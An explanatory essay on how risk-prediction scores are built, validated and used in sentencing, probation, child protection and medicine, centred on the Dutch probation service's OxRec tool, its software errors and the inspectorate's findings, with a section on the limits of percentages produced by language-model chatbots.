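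Models that perform about equally well can give the same person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), which includes a study of recidivism, found that models with almost the same accuracy can make sharply conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the analysis from yes-or-no predictions to risk estimates. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance varied in their predictions for individual patients. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) connects predictive multiplicity to the reference-class problem, because in both, the data don't determine a single probability for many individuals.

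However, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models agreed about prisoners much more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest. When models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest estimate. This gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but the lowest of several reasonable estimates will usually understate the risk on average, so an agency that adopted the rule shouldn't treat the result as a probability.

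The largest demonstration comes from heart disease. English guidelines recommended offering a statin to patients whose risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years reached 10%, as estimated by a tool called QRISK2. For *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), Pate, Emsley and colleagues built their own version of QRISK2 from the records of about 3.9 million patients. They then added more information in stages, including other illnesses, alcohol abuse, the calendar year and the patient's region. QRISK2 fills in missing measurements, such as blood pressure, with averages for similar people. In the last version, they used more realistic estimates instead.

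Among women whose risk was between 9% and 10% in the first version of the tool, the average confidence interval was only 9.1% to 9.9%. In the last version, the middle 95% of those women had risks from 4.4% to 16.3%. Yet the versions had nearly the same Harrell's C, the most common measure of such tools. Harrell's C is the chance that, of two randomly chosen patients, the one with the higher score becomes ill sooner. For women, it rose from 0.86 to 0.87.

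Not all of this disagreement is arbitrary. Accounting for the calendar year changed the scores most, because the recorded rate of heart disease and stroke fell by about 4% a year during the study and the first version ignored the decline. The first version would have put about 6.7 million people in England at or above the threshold in 2016, and the last would have put 57% of them below it. If the decline was real, a version that accounts for it should estimate current patients' risk more accurately, although Pate and colleagues wanted further checks on whether statin use or changes in record-keeping had contributed. Harrell's C detects this kind of error poorly, because lowering everyone's risk together doesn't change their order.

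### Percentages from a language model

An officer could also paste the man's file into a chatbot and ask how likely he is to reoffend. The chatbot's language model generates text one piece at a time, using probabilities it learned from a vast amount of writing. If the answer contains "34%", the model generated that figure the same way as the words around it. The figure may reflect published reoffending rates in the training data, and some chatbots can look up statistics or do calculations before answering. But unless the chatbot runs an established formula, its number does not come from a defined group of past cases, so there is no basis for a confidence interval.

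The word "reoffend" also leaves open which outcome counts and over what period, but the officer can specify both. She should be more worried if the figure changes when she rewords the question without changing its meaning, or gives the same facts in a different order.

If ten attempts all produced answers near 34%, she would know that the model was consistent, but all ten could still be wrong in the same direction. The spread of repeated answers therefore can't replace a confidence interval.

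In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) found this combination of consistency and error in a related task. They gave language models simulated predictions from another system and asked them to explain the risk in words. They varied the subject matter and the amount of randomness in the models' answers, and repeated each test ten times. The models' descriptions were consistent but didn't accurately reflect the size of the risk, and they varied with the subject matter. Supplying summary figures for the predictions reduced this effect, but the descriptions were still inaccurate. If an agency had a chatbot turn the man's 34% into a sentence for a court report, it would therefore need to check the sentence.

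Language models seem to do better at turning words into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 of them on 11 expressions such as "even chance" and "certain", asking for a single number either alone or with an explanation. Every model put the expressions in the right order, and the numbers were largely consistent with those people had given in 20 earlier studies, although they varied somewhat with the model and the form of the question.

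Neither experiment tested whether a model's own estimate of a person's risk matches what happens to similar people. Using the word "unlikely" correctly is weak evidence of this, because a model can do so and still be wrong about which events are unlikely. To find out, an agency would have to run one version of a model, with one fixed set of instructions, on past cases whose outcomes the agency knew but the model had never been given. If the agency later changed the version or the instructions, it would have to repeat the test.

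## Has the score been tested, and would anyone notice if it were wrong?

An established formula needs testing against known outcomes as much as a chatbot does. Before the officer relies on the man's 34%, she should know whether people with higher scores are reconvicted more often than people with lower ones, and whether about 34 in 100 people with his score are reconvicted. Researchers call the first property discrimination and the second calibration. A score can have either without the other, and even when a formula has both, a software fault can give the officer the wrong score.

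### Ranking people and getting the percentages right

Discrimination here means how well a score separates people who had the target event from people who didn't, not prejudice. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Suppose two people with new convictions scored 34% and 16%, and three without scored 10%, 14% and 22%. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second gives six pairs. The person with the new conviction scored higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

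A score unrelated to the outcome has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The Dutch inspectorate's report on probation algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, uses a common set of labels in which an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 is "limited" and 0.7 to 0.8 is "reasonable".

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the percentages are all too high or all too low, as can happen when the base rate changes. Conversely, the agency could give all 740 people its office supervised a score of 22%, their overall rate of new convictions. The percentage would be right on average, but the AUC would be 0.5 and the score would not help an officer decide whom to see first.

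Builders can measure both properties on the data they used to set the weights, but the results will usually overstate how well the score performs, because the weights partly fit chance patterns in that sample. External validation tests the finished score on other people, places or years. It shows whether the ranking and the percentages are still accurate, and a score can pass on one and fail on the other.

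Validations often check only how well a score ranks people by risk. Dutch probation staff use Static-99R for sexual offences. Researchers tested it on Dutch men who were in prison or a treatment institution between 1995 and 2002, and found an AUC of 0.74. They did not examine its calibration, so nobody knows whether a Dutch man with six points deserves the label "high". Staff also use two companion tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, and the inspectorate found no sign that anyone had validated either in the Netherlands.

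### When most flags are wrong

A good AUC doesn't show what share of a tool's warnings are right, because that also depends on the base rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people will have the target event, a base rate of 5%. If a tool flags 70% of those 50 and mistakenly flags 20% of the other 950, it gives 35 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so about 16% of its warnings are right.

| | Event | No event | Total |
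|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 flags are right, or about 16%. The tool is still informative, since a flagged person is about eight times as likely to have the event as an unflagged one. But a reviewer who takes a flag to mean the event will probably happen will be wrong about most flagged people.

The AUC of this yes-or-no flag is 0.75, counting ties as half. If the tool flagged the same shares of people with and without the event in a group where 30% had it, the AUC would still be 0.75, but 210 of 350 flags would be right, or 60%. An agency that knows only the AUC can't tell which situation it is in. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The tool classifies 795 of the 1,000 people correctly, whereas a tool that never flagged anybody would be correct for 950.

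Los Angeles County had a more extreme result with Project AURA, a child-protection pilot that ended in 2014. *The Number That Knocks* (2026), from the transparency group Project Milk Carton, recounts that the tool correctly identified 171 cases at the highest risk and produced 3,829 false positives, so about 4% of its flags were right. The county reported that so many alerts threatened to overwhelm its system, and dropped the tool. It later adopted a different model after a pilot that the county said improved children's safety.

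### Thousands of children at 90%

Illinois's child-protection agency signed a $366,000 contract in 2016 for a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 100, supposed to be the probability of death or serious injury. Project Milk Carton, relaying Chicago Tribune reporting, says more than 4,100 children scored 90% or higher. The tool gave 369 children under nine a score of 100%.

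Anyone can check whether these figures are plausible by doing one multiplication. If the percentages were calibrated, at least 0.9 × 4,100 = 3,690 of those children would die or suffer a serious injury. The account doesn't include the actual number, so we can't tell from it how far off the scores were. Some children might also have been safe only because the agency stepped in. But an agency that sees a total this high should ask for evidence of calibration before it acts on the scores.

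One possible explanation is that the number was a rank. If the tool had spread children evenly over the values from 1 to 100, about eleven times as many would have scored 90 or more as scored 100, because eleven of those values are 90 or above. The reported counts, 4,100 and 369, have almost exactly that ratio. This is conjecture, and the match could be a coincidence, particularly as the smaller count covers only children under nine. If it is right, the tool might have ranked children reasonably well even though its percentages were meaningless. There is similar uncertainty over Poland's 20%.

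The agency's director ended the programme in December 2017 because the tool was not reliably finding the cases that mattered most. It had missed children whose deaths drew wide publicity. A few missed deaths are weak evidence about how well a tool ranks, since the tool in the example above also misses 15 of 50 events. To judge the ranking, the agency would have needed to compare the scores of all the children who came to harm with the scores of those who didn't.

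### "Approximately 30%" better

In October 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections announced a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels. The department expects it to predict future violence more accurately "by approximately 30%" (Mathews, 2026, *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*). The announcement doesn't explain what would improve by 30%, so the figure could describe very different changes.

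| What improves by 30% | Before (invented) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violent prisoners the tool flags | 50% | 65% |
| Number of peaceful prisoners it flags by mistake | 190 | 133 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Amount by which the AUC exceeds chance | 0.60 (0.10 above 0.5) | 0.63 (0.13 above 0.5) |

An AUC of 0.78 would be a large improvement, while 0.63 would be barely noticeable. The department could also achieve the change in the table's first row by lowering the threshold and flagging more people, including peaceful ones. The claim leaves out how well the old system predicted violence, which acts count as violence, over what period, and whether the developers tested the new system on prisoners whose records they had not used to build it.

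The department plans to test the system in selected men's prisons before deciding on wider use. The pilot is due to start on 1 December 2026, with help from Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation. The results will be hard to interpret, because higher security levels restrict movement partly to prevent violence. If a prisoner rated dangerous goes to a stricter level and attacks nobody, the prediction may have been wrong or the restrictions may have worked. The department could get clearer evidence by calculating both the old and new classifications for each prisoner and looking closely at those whose level is the same under both.

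### From Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects

Dutch probation services had the OxRec tool externally validated before adopting it in 2018, but it still gave their staff wrong results for about seven years.

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a method from the 1970s designed to estimate patients' chances of survival (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026, *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*). As with the man's score, people chose the facts and the computer estimated a weight for each. The weights raise or lower the estimated rate of reoffending over time, so the same formula can give the risk of reoffending within one year and within two.

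The Dutch services wanted to use the formula on a broader group that included suspects and convicted people who had never been in prison. At their request, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. When one person who reoffended was paired with one who didn't, the formula gave the reoffender the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden (AUCs of 0.68 and 0.75).

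Changed definitions may have contributed to the decline. For 11 of the 13 facts, the Dutch version defined the answers differently from the Swedish data. In Sweden, for example, people counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for one's children. A Dutch volunteer with no paid job therefore gets the weight for employed people, although he would have counted as unemployed in the Swedish data. The Dutch group also had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish one, yet fewer of its members reoffended.

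The formula substantially overestimated the Dutch group's risk. The developers corrected this by multiplying every score by a constant, so that the average prediction matched the observed rate. This recalibration couldn't restore the AUC, because it left the order of the scores unchanged. To improve the ranking, the services would have had to re-estimate the weights from Dutch data. They could have done so during the validation or later, with the records they had collected since 2018, but they kept the Swedish weights.

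The original formula also used two facts that the Dutch version doesn't ask about. The services left out migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. Instead, the software gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had one. The Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software scores everyone as if they had none. OxRec still asks about other psychological problems, but an officer who knows that a man has psychosis cannot enter it, and the man's score will be too low.

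Filling a gap with one value for everybody can be acceptable in a study of a whole population, where the errors may cancel out or recalibration may correct them, but it doesn't work for individuals. Suppose a formula predicts the right total for 1,000 people but treats the 50 with psychosis like the rest. A check of the average would find no error, even though the formula understates the risk of those 50 and slightly overstates everyone else's.

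### Three errors in the software

The validation study at least disclosed most of these choices. But a validation tests a formula on a set of data, while officers see the output of a program that implements the formula. When the inspectorate compared the program's code with the published formula in 2025, it found three mistakes that had been in the code since 2018.

| Mistake | Effect on the result |
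|---|---|
| The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were the wrong way round | Too low for prisoners, too high for everyone else |
| The program counted people held for less than six months as non-prisoners | No further effect, since the swap gave them the prisoners' formula anyway |
| The weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571 | Too low for people who misuse drugs |

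The wrong drug weight is the least important of the errors that had an effect. Lowering the weight for drug misuse in the man's invented score from 0.57 to 0.51 would reduce his estimated risk only from 34% to 33%.

Swapping two formulas can do more damage. Suppose his agency used a starting value of −2.20 for people who had not been in prison and −1.90 for those who had. If the software gave him the second value by mistake, his total would rise from −0.66 to −0.36 and his risk from 34% to 41%. He would stay in the medium band, but someone whose correct risk was 26% would get 32% and move from low to medium.

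### What the 21% measures

To estimate the effect of all these problems, the inspectorate ran a computer simulation of every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million in all. For each combination, it compared the percentages and risk bands that the developers intended with those that the probation services' version gave.

| Type of reoffending | Same band | Band too low | Band too high |
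|---|---|---|---|
| General | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the percentage was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. Some were off by more than 15 points. These errors put about 21% of combinations in the wrong band. The errors for violent reoffending averaged about one point, because OxRec's predictions of violence differ less between prisoners and non-prisoners.

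The 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of people. In a list of every combination, each yes-or-no fact is true for half the entries. The simulation tested the effect of ignoring severe mental illness, so presumably half of its imaginary people had one, far more than in any real caseload. Suppose the band was wrong for 30% of people with such an illness and 12% of people without. With equal numbers of each, the overall figure is 21%. If only 5 in 100 real clients had a severe mental illness, it would be about 13%. Other imbalances could push the real figure up.

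The simulation may also misrepresent how often OxRec understated risk rather than overstated it. Three of OxRec's four answers for time in custody are six months or longer. If the list used all four, three quarters of its entries described people whose risk the swap understated, which would explain why 75% of the results were too low. But the probation services also assess suspects and people who have never been in prison, and the swap raised their results. If these people make up most of the real caseload, OxRec may have overstated risk more often than it understated risk.

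The simulation also measured departures from the intended formula, which is itself imperfect, and didn't compare scores with what people went on to do. It counted the omission of migration background and severe mental illness as well as the programming mistakes, so the 21% doesn't measure the harm from the software errors alone.

The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gave a different figure, stating that the risk had been wrong in "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. A member of parliament asked the state secretary for justice about this figure. The reply, Van Bruggen's *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), gave 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending but did not explain the difference.

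The figures would be consistent if the press release counted every case in which at least one of the two bands was wrong. If the two kinds of error were independent, that share would be:

1 − (0.788 × 0.942) = 0.258

The true share must be between about 21% and 27%. The lower figure assumes that every wrong band for violence coincided with a wrong band for general reoffending, and the higher figure assumes that they never coincided. "A quarter" is within this range, though it could also be a loose rounding of 21%. Either way, the word "recommendations" is wrong, because the inspectorate simulated results from the tool and did not examine officers' actual recommendations.

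### Why nobody noticed

An officer could hardly have spotted the errors from the scores. A score of 41% seems as reasonable as one of 34%, and probation staff often never find out whether the people they assess reoffend. OxRec isn't automatically updated with outcomes either, so continued use would not correct its mistakes.

Staff also couldn't see how OxRec calculated a result, because the software hid the weights. Seeing them would have helped an officer judge whether a particular result made sense. But she would have noticed the wrong drug weight only by comparing it with the research paper, and she might have missed the swap altogether, because it concerned which formula the program used.

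The training taught staff that they could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, but a training podcast also told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, which would mean an AUC of 0.5. In effect, it told officers who found a result odd to distrust their own judgement, the only thing that could have alerted them to a problem. Research comparing tools with professionals finds that tools predict better on average, which is a much weaker claim. Dutch officers also work through a structured questionnaire on housing, work, addiction and other parts of a person's life before they see the score.

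The podcast advised checking whether a low score was only a point or two short of the medium band. This was also of little use, because in the simulation the average error in the percentage for general reoffending was more than twice that gap.

OxRec was the last step before the officer's decision. The software displayed the result and immediately prompted her for a final judgement, which the inspectorate warned could lead to anchoring. In 2023 and 2024, final judgements matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases. The inspectorate interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it reduced the need to think and give reasons, or that it could settle doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the tool.

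We can't tell from the 78% how often officers adopted a wrong result, but the probation services could learn more from their own records by recalculating the intended band for past cases and checking whether officers agreed with OxRec less often when its band was wrong. A clear drop would suggest that officers had noticed something was wrong, as call screeners did in Allegheny County. If officers agreed just as often when the band was wrong, their own knowledge of the case probably gave them little protection against the error.

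A simple software test would have been the most effective safeguard. The formula was public, so a programmer could have entered a few invented people, worked out their results by hand and compared them with the program's. The inspectorate found that the program's results never exactly matched the intended ones, so a handful of cases covering prisoners and non-prisoners would probably have exposed the swap. But the services tested the software inadequately, had no schedule for repeating the validation, and had no single person or committee responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge about the algorithms was scattered across three organisations.

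In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied in an article written with Seena Fazel, who had led the tool's development. They argued that the Dutch version didn't ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. A small average effect doesn't rule out discrimination, and the inspectorate later criticised the service for never investigating it. The dispute was about the neighbourhood score, not the errors the software was producing at the time, which averaged about five percentage points.

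### The response, and the effects nobody measured

The inspectorate told the probation services about its first findings in July 2025. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen told parliament that they could not have stopped earlier, because so many staff used the tool and needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of their advice. Officers now assess risk without OxRec and have a colleague review their work. They still use the three tools for sexual offences, in which the inspectorate found no programming mistakes.

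The probation services say that OxRec never made the decision. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's letter to parliament, passes on their description of it as a "mirror" in which officers check their own judgement. The government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, likewise states that there is always meaningful human intervention, and cites research commissioned by the probation service as showing that staff work as intended. This may well describe what officers did, but it is a poor defence of the tool. Checking a judgement against a score is useful only if the score is accurate, and officers could not have known that OxRec's scores were not.

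The ministry's letter and its answers to parliament contain no response from the Oxford developers to the findings. The inspectorate found the programming mistakes in the probation services' own software and did not blame the developers for them. It said explicitly that it had not judged the scientific quality of the algorithms.

Nobody knows how the errors affected the people OxRec assessed. The inspectorate did not study whether wrong results changed the services' advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received a harsher punishment than they should have because of an algorithm's estimate, and the answer was no. Another member asked how many violent offenders had been released early, and got no number.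 Neither answer is reassuring, because nobody had looked for such cases.

The ministry argues that the effects are impossible to reconstruct, since every recommendation rested on a human judgement that nobody can repeat. This is true of any single case but less convincing for the caseload as a whole, because researchers can estimate an average effect without knowing what each officer was thinking. They could compare the advice about people whom the errors moved into another band with the advice about people who had similar intended scores and stayed in the correct band. They could also compare advice given shortly before the correction in autumn 2025 with advice given in the months between the correction and the pause.

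The probation services intend to bring OxRec back. According to the Algorithm Register, they are repeating the Dutch validation, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid has said they will check the whole program before using it again. They need both, because a new validation could confirm that the formula works and still miss another mistake in the code.

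## Does the predicted risk answer the decision at hand?

Suppose the man's score has passed every test, the software has no errors, and 34% is exactly right. What to do about him still depends on how bad each possible mistake would be and how much the available action would change the outcome.

### A threshold comes from two costs

In the simplest case, a judge must either detain the man for the two years the score covers or release him. Assume for now that detention always prevents a new offence, and that every offence leads to a conviction. The judge can detain a man who would have stayed out of trouble, at a cost of N, or release one who then offends, at a cost of M. If his risk is p:

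expected cost of detaining him = (1 − p) × N

expected cost of releasing him = p × M

Detention has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, which rearranges to:

p > N / (N + M)

A judge must decide whether to detain a man whose predicted risk of offending is 34%. If needless detention is half as bad as a missed offence, the threshold for detention is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%, and she should detain him. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and she should release him. Two judges can therefore understand and accept the same estimate but reach different decisions because they weigh the mistakes differently.

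With the 33% threshold, detention and release have nearly equal expected losses, 0.33 and 0.34, if a missed offence counts as 1. A small error in the score could reverse the decision, but it would do little harm on average because the two losses are so close.

We can also use the rule to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two kinds of error. An agency that acts at 10% is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless intervention, even if no one there has thought about it. In the earlier example, the judge who feared criticism had in effect lowered her threshold from 40% to 25%.

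With the Public Safety Assessment, local officials weigh these harms, because each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning the scores into recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial of the tool in four Utah counties, where judges were much stricter than the framework recommended. When the framework recommended release without cash bail, judges who couldn't see the recommendation still required cash in about 80% of cases, and those who could see it did so in about 72%. These decisions alone don't show whether the judges worried more about missed offences than the officials who wrote the framework did, or thought the defendants riskier than the tool indicated.

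### When acting only lowers the risk

Few actions prevent harm as reliably as detention does while it lasts. If closer supervision would lower the man's risk from 34% to 30%, the relevant figure for his probation officer is the reduction of four percentage points. She would have to supervise 25 people like him more closely to prevent one new conviction, on average.

Supervision also has a cost, C, for everyone who receives it, so the rule becomes:

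(risk without supervision − risk with supervision) × M > C

Suppose the officer considers close supervision a tenth as bad as a new offence, counting both her time and the man's loss of freedom. Supervision is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a new offence by more than ten percentage points. The man doesn't qualify, but someone whose risk would fall from 20% to 8% does, even though that person's risk is lower to begin with.

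The man's score can't supply the second percentage. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes between the risk if an agency does nothing, the risk given what agencies did in the past, and the effect of intervening. The 34% is a risk given past practice, because it is based on people the probation service was already supervising.

Comparing people who did and didn't get an intervention isn't enough to show its effect. Among Utah defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and whose judges couldn't see its advice, 14.0% of those given cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. Cash bail may have raised the rate, but judges may also have required it from riskier people.

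Imai and colleagues sort people into four groups by what they would do under each decision. Among 100 people like the man, the sizes of these groups could vary widely and still give the same two risks of 34% and 30%.

| Group | Offends without supervision | Offends with supervision | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 66 | 60 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 4 | 10 |
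| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 30 | 24 |

In the last column, supervision prevents ten people from offending but leads six others to offend, perhaps because the appointments made them lose their jobs. Nobody can tell which column is right, because we can't observe the same person both with and without supervision.

The researchers avoid this problem by restricting how a decision-maker may value outcomes. She can assign one value to what happens and another to what would have happened under the alternative, then add them. She then needs only the two overall risks. But she can't give extra weight to an offence that supervision caused, though some officials would surely want to.

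Imai and colleagues have not yet built a score of this kind. In their Utah analysis, the estimated benefit of giving judges the existing tool varied with how much weight the researchers gave to the harms of bail and of new crimes, which is a value judgment.

### The people at highest risk may not benefit most

Agencies often help the people with the highest scores first because they assume those people have the most to gain. That assumption can be wrong even if an intervention reduces everyone's odds by the same proportion. Lowering the man's risk from 34% to 30% reduces his odds by about 17%. The same reduction in odds could lower another person's risk by more or less than four percentage points, depending on their starting risk.

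| Risk without supervision | Risk with supervision | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 1.5 |
| 34% | 30.0% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 88.2% | 1.8 |

The person at 90% benefits less than half as much as the man. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) found a similar pattern in a field experiment with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. Randomly chosen students got emails and texts reminding them to renew their federal financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

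The researchers estimated that a college that could remind only some of its students to apply for aid should start with those whose chances of applying were intermediate, and that starting with those least likely to apply would work very badly. In one year, reminding the best-chosen half of students would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Students who were no longer enrolled responded less to the reminders, presumably because many of them had no use for the aid.

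But reminders are a weak intervention, and stronger ones may help people who are worse off. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a treatment for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average. In the job-training trial, the benefit was about the same at every level of risk. The estimates were too uncertain to show much about any single trial.

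Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random. Choosing by estimated benefit clearly did better than choosing by risk only in the trial of small classes, because the other trials had too little information to predict who would benefit. The researchers also simulated much better predictions by using people's actual outcomes, and choosing by benefit then easily did best. That result is an upper limit, since no agency can see outcomes in advance.

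None of these trials concerned crime, but they suggest that an agency that knows nothing about who benefits can reasonably start by ranking people by risk. It should then check whether the people at highest risk benefit most. An agency could also combine risk with expected benefit. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) compares giving a programme to every patient whose predicted risk is above 25% with giving it to the patients expected to benefit most at each level of risk.

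### Does seeing a score make risk count for more?

Officials usually have aims besides reducing risk. Releasing a defendant protects his liberty, and a government loan may help someone whom banks have turned away. A score quantifies only the risk, so quantification fixation could lead officials to neglect their other aims.

The experiment in which 340 judges sentenced a poor or a well-off defendant couldn't show whether judges who saw the assessment gave risk more weight or changed their estimates of it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tried to separate these explanations with 2,140 online participants. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others applicants for government home-improvement loans.

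In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and some didn't. About three quarters decided whether to detain or reject each of 30 people, and the rest estimated the risk of 40 people. Nobody did both, because asking for an estimate could have made participants think more about risk. So Green and Chen assumed that the decision-makers perceived the average risk that the other participants estimated under the same conditions.

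| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk of defendants | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Average estimated risk of loan applicants | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loan applicants rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The loan score lowered the estimated risk by 14 points, yet participants didn't approve more loans. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In a simulation where the score changed only the estimates of risk, rejections fell to 14.9%.

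In the pretrial setting, seeing the score made participants' decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. Each ten-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. With the score, participants were less likely to detain defendants whose risk they perceived as 30% and more likely to detain those at 60%. In simulations, this shift lowered the detention rate by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap by 1.9 points. Participants seemed unaware of the shift. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

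But the averages may exaggerate the change. Suppose every participant detains anyone whose risk they estimate at above 45%. Without a score, half of them estimate one defendant's risk at 15% and half at 55%, an average of 35%. For a second defendant, half estimate 35% and half 75%, an average of 55%. Half the participants would therefore detain each defendant. If a score led everyone to estimate 35% for the first defendant and 55% for the second, they would all release the first and detain the second. Decisions would follow the average risk estimate much more closely, although nobody had changed their threshold.

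The loan result may also have a simpler explanation. People who don't know how often borrowers default may give high percentages when asked for an estimate, but not use them when they decide. Correcting their estimates would then not change their decisions.

Green and Chen report ruling out the related explanation that the score only made participants more confident in their estimates. The experiment is good evidence that better predictions don't necessarily lead to matching changes in decisions. It is weaker evidence that people started to care more about risk, and it doesn't show whether judges or loan officers would respond the same way.

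### The case against deciding by prediction

Some critics think agencies should generally avoid basing important decisions on predictions about individuals. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, direct this argument at systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide about the person accordingly. They examined eight such systems, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-protection score, and raised seven objections:

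- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't keep him.
- The target may be a poor proxy for the real concern.
- The people in the data may differ from those the system assesses.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated but imperfect score can't also give them equal false positive rates.
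- Giving people a real chance to contest results uses up the staff time that the system was supposed to save.
- People may change their behaviour or their answers to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues argue that these problems come from the method itself, so better engineering won't remove them. The objections undermine developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The researchers conclude that an agency should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer has answered the objections. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they put the conclusion differently, arguing that the approach fails "on its own terms".

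There was some evidence for every objection in all eight cases, but much of it was indirect. For a life-insurance tool, the evidence for all seven objections is partial or circumstantial, partly because companies disclose so little. Showing that a system has a flaw also doesn't show that decisions would be better without the system.

Defenders of scores can reply that unaided decisions also rest on predictions. A judge who detains a man because he seems dangerous makes a forecast without specifying the event, the period or the probability, so nobody can check whether such forecasts are calibrated. She also learns from arrests rather than crimes, and from the people earlier judges released. Wang and colleagues concede much of this. They describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and accept that formal systems can make discrimination easier to see.

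Kleinberg and colleagues say that some decisions need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella won't affect the weather. According to *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), this idea has led to influential studies of health policy, legal decisions and hiring. But Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like the umbrella decision.

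The umbrella example works because everybody knows what an umbrella does. Detention is the closest equivalent in criminal justice, since it prevents most offences while it lasts. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make people more likely to reoffend. For supervision or treatment, a prediction is not enough without evidence of their effect.

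The reply about hidden predictions is also weaker when a score replaces a fixed rule instead of a judge's impression. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with an accident-risk score, expecting fewer accidents and more licensed teenagers. But families move to neighbourhoods that improve their children's scores, nobody knows in advance when a child will qualify, and those who fail can't find out why. An age limit is also based on a crude prediction, but everyone can understand it and plan around it, and legislators can debate it openly.

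Agencies can also help whole schools or neighbourhoods instead of selecting individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which selecting individuals does better only when inequality between the schools or neighbourhoods is low and the budget is high. Another option is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though Wang and colleagues accept that this may not suit bail decisions.

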